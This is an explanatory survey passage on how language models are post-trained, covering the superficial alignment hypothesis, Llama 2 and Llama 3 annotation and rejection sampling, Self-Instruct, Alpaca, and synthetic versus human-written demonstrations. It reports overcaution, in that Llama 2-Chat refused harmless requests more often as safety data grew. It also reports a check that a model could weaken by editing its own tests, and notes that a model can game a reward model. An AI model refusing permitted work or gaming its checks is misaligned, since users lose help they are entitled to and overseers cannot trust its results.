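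*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers trained base models on one narrow task, such as writing poems or solving school mathematics problems, and then gave them unrelated requests. The models followed instructions more broadly instead of answering everything with a poem or a calculation. This supports the view that the ability is already present, but it fits poorly with LIMA's account that examples select a format, since training on poems should then select poems. It seems that almost any consistent set of answers can push a base model towards answering, while good and varied demonstrations affect how well it answers.

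### Measuring how much tuning adds

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because LIMA's definition never specified what counted as knowledge, a capability or a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. The complexity of the task given the model is

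$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

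When a program contains examples, the model itself compresses them, so a demonstration that the model could almost have written takes up little space. A token the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.01 takes nearly seven. This bit count is essentially the SFT loss with logarithms to base 2.

The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics without help. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra's results, arguing that a small amount of information can be enough for a good score even if a nearly perfect one takes far more.

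The reply is fair, but it gives up the LIMA claim that mattered most to developers, that a small dataset is nearly as good as a large one. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The researchers found no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the tuning to count as superficial. Their program lengths are also upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

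The paper also compared pretrained models with versions that had completed their developers' full post-training. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Short programs were enough to get the best results from the post-trained model, while the pretrained one needed programs of several gigabytes. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be due to training examples for the same benchmark in the post-training data. Even so, a gain of 24 points is hard to describe as a change of format.

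### Reasoning and changes inside the model

In 2025, two projects, s1 and LIMO, extended the case for small datasets to reasoning problems, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite both as evidence that adapting a model takes little data. But a worked solution shows a model a way of tackling the problem as well as a format. The source of the solutions also matters, because a thousand generated by a stronger reasoning model would pass on some of that model's methods and would not show that a thousand written by people could do the same.

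Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied Lin's token comparison to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. They checked how often 1.5-billion-parameter models would have chosen a different token. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model fell early in the answer and stayed low. Disagreement between the reasoning model and a small model without reasoning training fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

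The difference in size cannot explain the whole result, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to reason agreed closely with the large one throughout. Many of the disagreements were over words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence. These would count as style in Lin's analysis, but a stylistic habit can be a large part of the ability to reason. "Wait", for example, can lead a model to check a calculation and correct it. Li and colleagues found that when the large model wrote only the opening words of some sentences and a smaller one finished them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four reasoning tests.

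Looking inside a model might be a better way to separate the two. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a small Google model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, before and after SFT on four narrow tasks. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction, never fell below 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features that people can often interpret. The similarity of those features fell as low as 0.557, with the largest changes in the later layers. Some of the affected features concerned programming, even when the training task did not.

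The low figure shows that similar activations can hide real changes, but it does not show that the model gained new abilities, because changes of format could also switch features on and off. The model was small and had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment did not cover the step from base model to assistant that the hypothesis is about.

### Which version survives

A modest version of the hypothesis has good support. For everyday requests, a strong base model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and a small, varied set of well-written demonstrations can get it to answer in a useful form. The evidence includes LIMA's results, its 30 dialogues, URIAL's three examples, and the finding that formatting errors level off after about 100 examples.

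The original wording is a stronger claim because it covers capabilities as well as knowledge. Models continue to improve at mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning with further training, and fine-tuning can teach a model facts that were missing from its pretraining data. Tuning probably adds little information compared with pretraining, but a developer cannot use this to decide how many examples to buy.

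To build even a small training set, the LIMA team had to find or write answers good enough to imitate, make them consistent and notice which kinds of request were missing. They describe this work as mentally demanding and hard to scale up. They also found the resulting model less robust than commercial products, because unlucky sampling or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. Meta's Llama 2 team, which also came to favour quality over quantity, had to produce demonstrations for a model that the public would use.

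## Llama 2, Llama 3 and the move from writing answers to choosing them

Meta stopped buying human-written answers for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in July 2023, once it had 27,540 of them. It put much more annotation work into preference comparisons, collecting over a million. A year later, models generated most of the data Meta used in Llama 3's post-training. Meta's reports on the two models give reasons for the change, some better supported than others.

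### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 answers

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta began SFT with public instruction data, but many of the datasets lacked variety and quality, particularly for teaching a model to hold a conversation. Meta set aside millions of these examples, paid vendors for several thousand higher-quality ones, and got notably better results. The paper notes that LIMA reached a similar conclusion.

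The annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. One asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, then wrote one with a line for each. Another asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, then wrote a polite refusal. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that Meta told the annotators to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first for training data.

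Candidate annotators had to pass four tests, which covered grammar, reading, writing style, sensitive topics and agreement with Meta's own ratings. The last test required written answers to at least six prompts. Reviewers then approved, corrected or rejected each annotation. Even so, Meta found that data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality.

Meta's researchers also compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model they had trained on such data. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. The check was small and informal, and Meta gives no percentage, but it convinced the team that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers.

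Meta also switched entirely to RLHF for safety training after a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were by then often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. The early SFT models still had serious safety gaps. When prompted, one wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, while the final version refused to write one.

### The cost of writing and the cost of judging

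For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated on a four-point scale how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every human-written answer.

Judging answers is quicker than writing them, as a rough calculation with assumed working speeds shows. The answers in Meta's comparisons average 234 tokens, or perhaps 175 words. Writing one at 20 words a minute would take almost nine minutes, while reading two at 230 words a minute would take about a minute and a half. Checking facts would add time to both tasks.

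A written answer gives the model more information than a choice between two answers, because it supplies a target at every token. A choice with four degrees of strength has eight possible outcomes, so it carries at most three bits. Many of Llama 2's developers at first preferred written answers for this reason.

Judging answers was also expensive in total. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post, estimates that Meta paid about $8 million for its preference data, or a little under $6 per comparison. The figure is rough, and the newsletter had previously put it at $20 million. Lambert also writes that RLHF costs far more than simple instruction tuning once computation, data and time are included. Meta calls reinforcement learning cost-effective, which is most plausible for extra spending on a model that can already answer prompts reasonably well.

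Meta also argues that even good annotators write very differently from one another, and that SFT teaches the model to reproduce their clumsy answers along with their best ones. When annotators compare answers, they can mark the clumsy ones down. Meta reports that the worst answers disappeared over successive versions of the model.

Meta also argues that an SFT model can write no better than the most skilled annotators, whereas people can recognize good answers they could not have written, much as someone who cannot paint can still criticize a painting. The second claim is convincing, but the limit on SFT is probably less strict than Meta suggests, since a model also draws on its pretraining. InstructGPT, for example, could answer questions about code although such tasks were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

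People also disagree when they judge answers. When three evaluators rated the helpfulness of the same Llama 2 answers, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For safety, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Comparisons may be more consistent than written answers, but they still reflect a good deal of personal taste.

### Where judging fails

Comparing two answers is of limited use when both are bad. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so even the preferred one was unsafe, whereas a person writing from scratch could have supplied a safe answer.

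Judges also have to be able to check what they read. An annotator who cannot find the false step in a proof, or the bug in a program, may choose the answer that is better presented. GPT-4o did this when it preferred the mathematics answers of a model trained on LIMA's data, even though most of those answers were wrong. Llama 2's results are little evidence of how well people would judge such answers, because evaluators compared it with ChatGPT and other models on prompts that included no coding or reasoning.

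Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests because of the words they contain. Llama 2-Chat refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it mistook it for a drug. On 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added more safety data.

### Rejection sampling step by step

Meta used the comparisons to train reward models, which could then choose among many more answers than people had time to read. Rejection sampling turns those choices into new training examples:

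1. Take a prompt, such as one that an annotator wrote for a comparison.
2. Have the latest model write several answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score each answer with the reward model.
4. Keep the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept, as if they were demonstrations.
6. Collect comparisons of the new model's answers, update the reward model and repeat.

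OpenAI had done something similar for text-davinci-002, with people grading the samples.

The method works because a model's best answer is often much better than its typical one. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sample matches a good human answer. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ samples does so is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.2$, ten samples contain at least one good answer 89% of the time. With $p = 0.01$, the chance is only 10% with ten samples and 26% with 30. If the model lacks a fact or a method altogether, drawing more samples will hardly help.

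The reward model then has to pick the best answer. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the better answer in 81% of pairs where annotators had rated one significantly better, but in only 55% of pairs they found nearly equal. Suppose one of ten samples is significantly better than the other nine. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a reward model that is right on 81% of pairs would rank that sample first about 41% of the time. That is much better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the model would still pick one of the worse answers more than half the time.

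A reward model also becomes less accurate as the language model changes, because it has to score kinds of answers it was not trained on. Meta therefore collected weekly batches of comparisons, using answers from recent versions of the language model.

Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports considerable improvement, but gives no figures. Through the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling. For later versions, it applied PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, after rejection sampling.

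### How Meta made Llama 3's answers

With Llama 3, Meta made rejection sampling a regular source of SFT data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators compared answers from two models and sometimes improved the better one by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Meta ranked edited answers above the originals and trained a reward model on the comparisons.

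A recent model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected one. Meta fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers and other data. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model to score new ones. Models from one round wrote the candidate answers for the next.

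Meta still called the fine-tuning step SFT, "even though many of the training targets are model-generated". It lists only "small amounts" of human-curated data among the main sources. By subject, 53% of the examples were general English, 21% were reasoning and tools, and 15% were code. The published shares don't show how much of the text people wrote, except for languages other than English.

| Area | What people contributed | Other sources of answers |
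|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations collected with the help of a model specialized in code | Over 2.7 million model-written examples |
| Languages other than English | 2.4% of examples, from linguists and native speakers | Converted datasets (44.2%), translated reasoning problems (34.6%), rejection sampling (18.8%) |
| Mathematics | Questions on skills where the model was weak | Model-written solutions, filtered by final answer |
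| Long documents | Very little, because reading them is tedious and slow | Answers and summaries from earlier versions of Llama 3 |
| Tool use | Choices and edits for each message | Model-written examples of basic tool use |

Meta accepted that intensive human annotation could in theory fix the model's weaknesses in code, but it used models to generate most of the examples because this was cheaper, easier to scale and not limited by annotators' expertise. However, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers did not help, and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore added an objective check, in which software parsed each program and ran tests on it, and the model had to fix any errors. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The check was imperfect because the model had also written the tests and could change them.

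When Meta kept only rejection-sampled code that another Llama model had given full marks, benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta had to revise answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Without such revisions, rejection sampling can fill a dataset with problems that the model already solves fairly well.

People had a larger role in teaching Llama 3 to use a search engine, run Python and query a mathematics service. These tasks can take several messages, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Before the conversation continued, annotators chose between two versions of each message, or edited one if both had major problems. Meta first trained the model on generated examples of simple tool use so that annotators would have less to edit. Meta left out rejection sampling because it brought no gains on the tool-use tests.

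This procedure resembles DAgger, with annotators correcting whole messages instead of single tokens. Unlike in DAgger, each conversation continued from the better or corrected message, so the model saw few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

Meta mostly avoided machine translation for languages other than English because it can sound unnatural and carry over English-speaking culture. Meta made an exception for math problems, whose simple language translated with few errors.

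Model-written answers also helped with the mismatch between what annotators know and what the model knows. Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a question about each, and sampled several answers. Llama 3 then checked the answers against the passage. If the model kept giving confident wrong answers, Meta trained it to decline the question. This check relied on a language model and on pretraining text, which Meta notes is not always correct, so Meta also collected some labelled data on sensitive topics where false claims are common.

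### Less disclosure in 2025

Meta published much less about Llama 4. According to Chalkidis, its April 2025 model card states that Meta combined human-generated data from vendors with synthetic data to reduce safety risks, and used language models to help select good prompts and answers. Neither statement shows how many answers people wrote.

Chalkidis examined documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. The useful detail came mostly from early reports, including those on InstructGPT and Llama 2, while newer documents focused on benchmark results and new capabilities. The survey, last updated in September 2025, mainly concerns preference data, so it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, but Chalkidis found no later account of how Meta chose its annotators. He warns that such omissions hide the labour behind the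 models.

Some smaller projects continued to publish these details. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), from a Polish language-model project, describes graduates who wrote prompts and answers by hand after four weeks of training. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and those who wrote technical examples had studied computer science. Experienced annotators with doctorates reviewed their work.

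## Self-Instruct and the replacement of human answers by model answers

Meta used model-written answers for Llama 3 partly because they were cheaper than human ones. University researchers had used them earlier because they could not afford a team of annotators. In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote only 175 short tasks, and GPT-3 generated the rest of its own training data.

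### The Self-Instruct loop

The lead researcher, Yizhong Wang, had also led Super-NaturalInstructions, which needed 88 contributors. The new method worked as follows:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks.
2. Code put eight instructions from this pool into a prompt, as a numbered list that stopped at "Task 9". Normally six of the eight were human-written and two came from earlier rounds. GPT-3 continued the list.
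3. GPT-3 judged whether each new task was a classification task, then wrote an example with an answer. For classification, it chose the label first and wrote an input to fit. Without this rule, it favoured one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. Filters rejected any instruction whose wording overlapped too closely with one already in the pool (a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also removed tasks about images and examples that gave different answers to the same input.
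5. The surviving instructions joined the pool, and the process repeated.
6. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting examples, with the prompts masked.

The second step takes advantage of GPT-3's tendency to respond to a task with more tasks, which had spoiled its reply to the frog prompt.

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples and cost about $600. The answers averaged 19 words. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of the examples.

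Training on this data still greatly improved GPT-3's score on the 119 unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Scores are ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100, and all the models have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
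| GPT-3 trained on both Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The tuned model scored 33 points higher than GPT-3 and within a point of text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer and stop. GPT-3 produced rambling, repetitive text, which ROUGE-L penalizes. An untuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7.

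The Self-Instruct model gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001 on 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email and programming. Two people who had helped write the instructions rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. OpenAI's later models did better than both. The near parity with text-davinci-001 therefore shows only that a model could replace one early set of human demonstrations, not all of OpenAI's human feedback.

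Adding more examples brought little improvement after about 16,000 instructions. But when Wang and colleagues improved the answers by having text-davinci-003 rewrite them all, the model trained on the new answers did 10% better in human ratings.

### Alpaca and the cost of a stronger writer

For *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), text-davinci-003 wrote both the instructions and the answers. The Stanford team kept the 175 human-written seed tasks from Self-Instruct, simplified its generation loop and obtained 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. These prices depend on the models and rates of March 2023, but they explain why so many groups copied the method.

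Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the model that had generated Alpaca's training data, in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the team, who warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

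Self-Instruct had trained a model on its own output, whereas Alpaca learned from the output of a different, stronger model, text-davinci-003. Alpaca's low price did not include most of the human work it relied on, because OpenAI had already paid people to write demonstrations and judge answers for its models. Alpaca benefited from some of that work by training on text-davinci-003's replies.

### Imitating a chatbot's style

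In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small model could acquire a chatbot's abilities this way. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They then trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens.

The results looked excellent at first. Crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model had also learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, the tuned model 81%, and ChatGPT on a second try 83%. Tuning raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%.

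Factual accuracy did not improve. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained how two machine-learning algorithms differ, using an overview, a list, and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers. The targeted data were 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test.

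| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection lowered both models' scores, while a much smaller targeted set brought the larger model's score close to ChatGPT's.

The drop from 20 to 15 is weak evidence that LLaMA forgot facts. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and a model that has learned to chat may put the right name inside a long sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between the conversational style and the benchmarks. The targeted data taught the short format along with any facts. The study does show that crowdworkers' ratings can rise while tested ability stays flat, as later happened in mathematics with LIMA's data.

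"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" includes no comparison with human-written answers. Its conclusion that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge would apply to human-written answers too. Larger base models improved the results far more than extra ChatGPT conversations did. Gudibande's team still recommended imitation as a way to avoid paying annotators when the base model is strong.

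### Human and model writers on the same base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, made the missing comparison between human-written and model-written data. They trained copies of LLaMA 13B on 12 public datasets, some of each kind, and gave every copy the same tests. The chat column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003. The average also includes a second reasoning test and a multilingual test.

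| Training data | Writer of the answers | Knowledge | School mathematics | Programming | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | People | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
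| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | People | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Human and GPT mixture | Both | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

Neither human-written nor model-written answers were consistently better. The human-written Dolly did slightly better than Alpaca, and OpenAssistant, also human-written, did about as well as GPT4-Alpaca. The quality of the writer mattered more, since Self-Instruct's data came last and replacing text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 as the writer of Alpaca's answers raised the average from 29.0 to 37.6. The best single dataset was ShareGPT, which pairs prompts people wrote for their own purposes with answers from chatbots.

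The chat column exaggerates some of these differences. GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with how many different tokens a model used, and GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions were two and a half times as long as text-davinci-003's.

The human mixture did well in mathematics largely because of a collection of research tasks with human-written reasoning steps, which by itself raised LLaMA's score from 14.5 to 40.0. Adding the model-written sets to the human mixture improved programming and chat the most. Combining the two sources worked better on average than using either alone, but this is not purely an effect of who wrote the examples, because adding the model-written sets also nearly doubled their number, from about 250,000 to 490,000.

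### Solutions that pass a check

Wrong answers were the main weakness of Self-Instruct's data. In mathematics and programming, software can remove many of them. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, compared human solutions with filtered model solutions on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and repeated three steps:

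1. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. An automatic check gave each solution a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the correct solutions, and the new model wrote the next set.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for solution $y$ to problem $x$. Training maximizes the average of

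$$r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A wrong solution contributes nothing because its reward is 0. For a correct one, this is the ordinary SFT loss with the sign reversed.

Models trained on their own correct solutions improved much more than models trained on human-written solutions, and the gains grew with model size. They also did better on related tests outside the training data, including a Hungarian school-leaving exam. The improvement diminished after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

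People still wrote the problems and supplied the means of checking the answers. Faulty reasoning can also pass the check if it reaches the right answer. In early trials, Singh and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to problems it had failed and asked for solutions. This substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning, so they left the step out. The method is also hard to extend to tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, which have no automatic test of correctness.

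In a smaller comparison, reported in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four small instruction-tuned models, each on 1,000 examples from a different reasoning dataset. They compared training on the original questions and answers, on the original questions with a stronger model's answers, and on new questions and answers from that model. Both kinds of synthetic data gave better results than the original data on all four datasets. The researchers think the main reasons were better formatting and clear step-by-step reasoning.

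Not all of this evidence counts against human writers. One of the datasets, ProntoQA, is machine-generated, and another consists of number puzzles. The two sets of mathematics problems come closer to testing human answers, but even there the model's answers may have produced better results because they showed more working.

The study's main experiment compared ways of choosing which questions to generate. A small model answered the available questions, and the stronger model wrote new ones similar to those the small model was least certain about. Choosing questions at random required 33% to 100% more data to match the best selection method. With 10,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 80.6% of school mathematics problems right, about the same as the 80.2% reported by a project that had used 1.8 million examples.

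A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher has a reliable way to make correct examples. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. The teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 22.6% of the puzzles. Kessler and colleagues gave o3-mini solved puzzles, such as 13 × 8 − 10 × 8, and had it replace two of the numbers with unknowns and solve for new values. Software checked the results. The student trained on the resulting examples solved 85% of the puzzles.

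### Why a correct human answer can train a model badly

One explanation is that the human wording is improbable for the model, and the SFT loss penalizes unfamiliar phrasing as much as unfamiliar ideas.

Suppose an annotator and a model each write a correct solution to a percentage problem. The annotator's is terse and idiosyncratic, and the model gives its typical token a probability of 0.2. The other solution uses the model's usual phrasing, and its typical token has a probability of 0.8. Training raises the score of each target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Training on the annotator's solution therefore raises the score of a typical token four times as much, and much of that change affects wording. It may also disturb abilities the model already had.

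*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) tested this idea on reasoning tasks. Before training, model-written answers were more predictable to language models than human-written ones. This familiarity contributed to better results after training and helped the models keep their performance on other reasoning tasks. The greater detail of model-written answers therefore does not fully explain their success.

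Familiarity is only a partial explanation. A model's own mistakes are also familiar to it, and it learns nothing from an answer it can already predict completely. A human answer can be improbable because it is awkwardly phrased or because it uses a method that is new to the model, so a developer who discarded every improbable human answer would lose some of the best ones.

Training on correct answers can also teach a model to guess, if those answers contain facts it has not learned. OpenAI had warned of this when it released ChatGPT. Gudibande's team repeated the argument as a reason not to train models to imitate stronger ones, but did not test it.

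In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked a PaLM 2 model short factual questions many times to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned copies on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts, including some it had previously known. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

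This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the experiment used short answers to isolated questions. The effect might be weaker or harder to measure in long replies, which mix known and unknown facts with reasoning and phrasing. A much stronger model can also supply as many facts unknown to the model being trained as a human writer can, so this explanation is a reason to prefer answers suited to that model, whether a human or a model wrote them.

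### What people still supply

People wrote only a small part of the chat answers in *Tülu 3* (late 2024), a leading open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. It lists about 939,000 SFT examples. Some 16,600, less than 2%, come from No Robots and OpenAssistant. Another 100,000 come from Aya and 90,000 from the FLAN collection, whose answers are mostly old dataset labels. Even if the answers from all four sources count as human-written, they make up 22% of the total. About 100,000 more examples pair real users' messages with GPT-4's answers. Language models wrote both the prompt and the answer for roughly 285,000 examples, or 30%, starting from short descriptions of imaginary people.

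The institute's OLMo 3 (2025) continued in this direction. Its reasoning version learned first from long worked solutions that other reasoning models had generated.

Another approach uses human-written text as the answer and has a model write the instruction. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a small set of seed examples, then had it write an instruction for each of many web documents and select the best instruction-document pairs. After two rounds, their LLaMA model outperformed, on a public leaderboard, every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's answers.

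Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, applied a similar idea to far more text. They collected millions of questions and requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates. For example, "How do I prune a rose in winter?" might become a question about how to care for any plant in any season. For each document, the procedure was:

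1. A search model found six templates that the document might answer, looking at different parts of the text.
2. A small language model filled in the gaps and marked the passage that answered the question. It could add a few words or rephrase slightly, but at least 80% of the answer had to come from the document.
3. Another model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the software kept those that scored 4 or 5.

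To save computation, the small model wrote only the beginning and end of each passage, and ordinary code copied the words between them. The published dataset contains over a billion pairs, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000. People wrote most of the words in the answers, but they wrote them for readers of web pages, and they wrote the original requests for other purposes too.

Patel's team trained models from scratch on the pairs, without ordinary pretraining. On three tests of the quality of written responses, these models outperformed models trained on the same number of tokens of the original documents. Those tests favor a model that has seen questions and answers throughout its training, so the result is weaker evidence of how much each model knows. It does make the distinction between pretraining and instruction tuning less clear, because the same human text can be used for both.

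But web documents do not always make good answers. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts from 14 fields, including law, history and literature. A model cleaned each document, wrote an instruction for it, and answered that instruction with the document as context. Fine-tuning the open base model Qwen3-8B on about 230,000 of these pairs raised its average score across eight groups of tests from 50.7 to 57.8. The official assistant version scored 60.7.

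When the team used the same source texts to reproduce an earlier method that matches documents with model-written instructions, the average fell to 37.6, well below the untrained base. Peng and colleagues concluded that the documents were useful as a source of facts and tone but unsuitable as answers. Claude models graded the writing and emotional-perception tests and may have preferred prose by another language model, but the difference between the two methods is too large to attribute to taste. *FineInstructions* avoids part of the problem of using documents as answers by choosing a passage that answers a specific question rather than a whole document.

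### Hired writers who use language models

Even a dataset that people were asked to write may contain model-written answers. OpenAssistant's organizers caught volunteers pasting in text from ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that it had become common to give crowdworkers help from language models.

The earliest estimate of how many crowd workers used language models dates from mid-2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and summarizing is easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the figure does not apply to specialists writing demonstrations.

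A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate of language model use at about 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. A client who wants human answers therefore has to pay for supervision as well as writing, and may still receive some model-written answers.

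## DeepSeek-R1 and the comparison of demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Most developers follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that a strong base model could learn to reason from scores alone, without an SFT stage. The resulting model's output was hard to read, so DeepSeek brought demonstrations back for DeepSeek-R1, the version it intended for users.

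### What an SFT model does in other methods

In OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, the SFT model had three jobs: starting point, anchor and comparator.

Reinforcement learning needs a good starting point because it can only reward answers that the model generates. If every attempt resembles GPT-3's reply to the frog prompt, there is no good story to reward. After SFT, most attempts at least answer the prompt.

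It needs an anchor because a reward model only approximates human judgement. A model that trains against it for long enough can find odd text that scores well and that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward at every token:

$$\beta \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{RL}}}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}}.$$

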